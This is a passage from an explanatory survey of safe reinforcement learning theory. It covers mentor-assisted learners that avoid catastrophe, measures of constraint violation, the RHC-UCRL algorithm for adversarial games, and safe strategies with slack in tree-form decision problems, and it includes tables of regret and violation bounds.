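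When one number describes each situation, the learner makes about 100 mistakes in a million rounds. Each mistake carries a risk of at most one in 10,000, so the total risk is at most about 1%. These figures and the table ignore constants and logarithms. The table shows how the guarantee weakens when it takes more numbers to describe a situation.

| Numbers describing a situation | Requests for help in a million rounds | Total risk beyond the mentor's |
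|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 530,000 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

With ten numbers, the learner asks for help most of the time, yet the bound is still too weak to be reassuring. The total risk tends to zero as the run gets longer, but extremely slowly.

A learner can avoid catastrophe without earning a high reward, and the 2024 paper left open whether one could do both without resets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can, even with infinitely many states. The learner's total shortfall from the mentor's reward and its number of requests to the mentor both grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The comparison starts the learner and the mentor in the same state and lets each follow its own path, so the shortfall includes any reward the learner loses by ending up in Hell.

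The survival guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the mentor's class of policies is simple enough. The reward guarantee assumes that fixed probabilities determine what follows each action, and an opponent who changes its replies would violate that assumption. In both cases, the learner is only about as safe as its mentor, and a mentor who has never seen the enemy's hidden reply can't warn the learner about it.

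### Limits that reward cannot offset

Some harms can be recovered from but still have to be limited. For example, a delivery company may have to keep accidents below a legal limit, and higher profits don't excuse a breach. The usual approach gives the learner a second score for safety, which must be at least some minimum *b*. Researchers often measure harm instead and keep it below a maximum, which is the same constraint with the sign reversed.

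The total violation over a run is the sum of every round's shortfall below *b*, counting rounds that meet the limit as 0. Some papers instead let good rounds cancel bad ones. A learner that alternates between 0.1 above and 0.1 below the limit for 1,000 rounds then has a total of 0, even though it broke the limit 500 times. Without cancelling, its total is 50. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) calls this stricter measure "hard" violation and notes that it is much more difficult to keep small.

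Even a small bound on this total permits some violations. If the total violation is 100 points over 10,000 rounds, the average is 0.01 points per round, but the learner may have violated the limit by one point in each of 100 rounds.

### Planning for a favourable world and a hostile opponent

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, published an algorithm called RHC-UCRL in April. It bounds both regret and total violation in games where an adversary helps to determine the next state. The learner knows how to calculate the reward and the safety score, but has to learn how the state changes. In each playthrough, it does the following:

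1. Start again from the same state, play the current policies for both sides, and record what happens.
2. Update the model of how states change, together with a margin of error. Every model within the margin remains plausible.
3. Choose the learner's policy that does best against its worst adversary in a favourable plausible model. Subtract a penalty of λ times any shortfall below the safety limit.
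4. Choose the adversary's policy that does the most damage to the learner's new policy in an unfavourable plausible model.

Optimism makes the learner try policies that may be good, and pessimism about the adversary makes it test their weaknesses. The usual method for handling limits combines reward and safety into one weighted score and uses a single worst adversary. Ganguly and colleagues can't use it, because the adversary that reduces reward most may not be the one that reduces safety most. When a car merges into traffic, for example, one driver might delay it the longest and another might come closest to hitting it. The penalty in step 3 is 0 whenever a policy meets the limit.

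A large λ keeps violations small. A policy that is really safe has no penalty in the favourable model, so the chosen policy's penalty can't exceed roughly the highest possible reward *R*. Its shortfall in that model is therefore at most about *R*/λ. But a large λ also magnifies the effect of errors in the model on regret. Ganguly and colleagues set λ = *T*^κ for a run of *T* playthroughs, with κ between 0 and 1/2. Their theorem writes both bounds as multiples of √*T*, but the multipliers depend on λ. Including them gives regret of order *T*^(1/2+κ) and violation of order *T*^(1−κ), apart from factors for the difficulty of learning the model. For 10,000 playthroughs, these come to:

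| κ | λ | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 250 | 4,000 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 4,000 | 250 |

The omitted factors can be enormous. One of them is *C*^*H*, where *H* is the number of steps and *C* depends on how sharply the game and the policies respond to small changes. If all the constants in *C* equal 1, this factor is about 255 million for a ten-step game.

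The guarantee also suits learning in a simulator better than learning against a live opponent, because the learner needs a reset after every playthrough and chooses the adversary's policy as well as its own. The violation bound covers only shortfalls against the policy the learner chose for the adversary, so a real opponent that behaved differently could cause more.

Ganguly and colleagues tested RHC-UCRL on two standard control tasks with added disturbances and compared it with an earlier version that ignores the safety limit. When balancing a pole on a cart, RHC-UCRL stayed below the cost limit of 30 and earned slightly more reward than the earlier version, which persistently exceeded the limit after about 1,000 playthroughs. When keeping a pendulum upright, the earlier version earned more reward but remained unsafe. They set λ by hand in these tests and left an algorithm with no violations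 to future work.

### Staying within the limit in every round

If the learner must meet the limit from the first round, it needs to know a strategy that does so. Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) show in *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* that knowing one may not be enough. In each round, their learner makes a series of decisions in a tree, and chance determines what it sees between decisions. After the round, it observes a reward and an amount of harm, both of which vary at random. How well it can do depends on its slack *s*, which is how much safer its known strategy is than the limit requires.

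| Requirement | Slack of the known strategy | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation in any round | None | Order *T* | 0 |
| No violation in any round | *s* | Order √*T*/*s* | 0 |
| Small total violation | Makes no difference | Order √*T* | Order √*T* |

The guarantees in the table hold with high probability. Without slack, the learner faces a version of the two-world problem. An untried strategy may be safe and profitable, but using it even occasionally might break the limit, so the learner can't try it to find out.

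Slack lets the learner mix untried strategies with the known one. Suppose safety scores run from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.5 and the known strategy scores 0.6. An untried strategy might score 0, so the learner can use it with probability at most 1/6 to keep the expected score at 0.5 or more. Once the learner has evidence that the new strategy scores at least 0.4, it can raise the probability to 1/2. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) uses this kind of mixing in slot-machine problems, always combining the learner's preferred choice with a strictly safe one.

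Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe two algorithms that satisfy initially unknown safety limits in games with many states. Both must know a strictly safe policy beforehand, observe the safety costs and restart periodically. A learner without a known safe policy can only aim to keep its total violation of the limits small. Pocelli (2026), in *Learning in Constrained Tree-Form Sequential Decision problems*, gives a faster method for doing this in tree-form problems. Its regret and total violation are of order √*T*, and safe rounds do not offset violations in other rounds. Pocelli has not yet tested the method in experiments.

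Bernasconi and colleagues also apply their algorithms to exploiting weak opponents in games. Their guarantees hold only against an opponent with a fixed strategy, because they require the probabilities in the tree to stay the same. If the opponent changes its strategy, even the known strategy may stop being safe.

The limit also covers only a strategy's expected cost, not what happens in each round. In the mixing example, the learner can meet the limit in every round while playing an untried strategy with probability one sixth. If that strategy leads to a trap, the learner has only a 16% chance of avoiding it for ten rounds.
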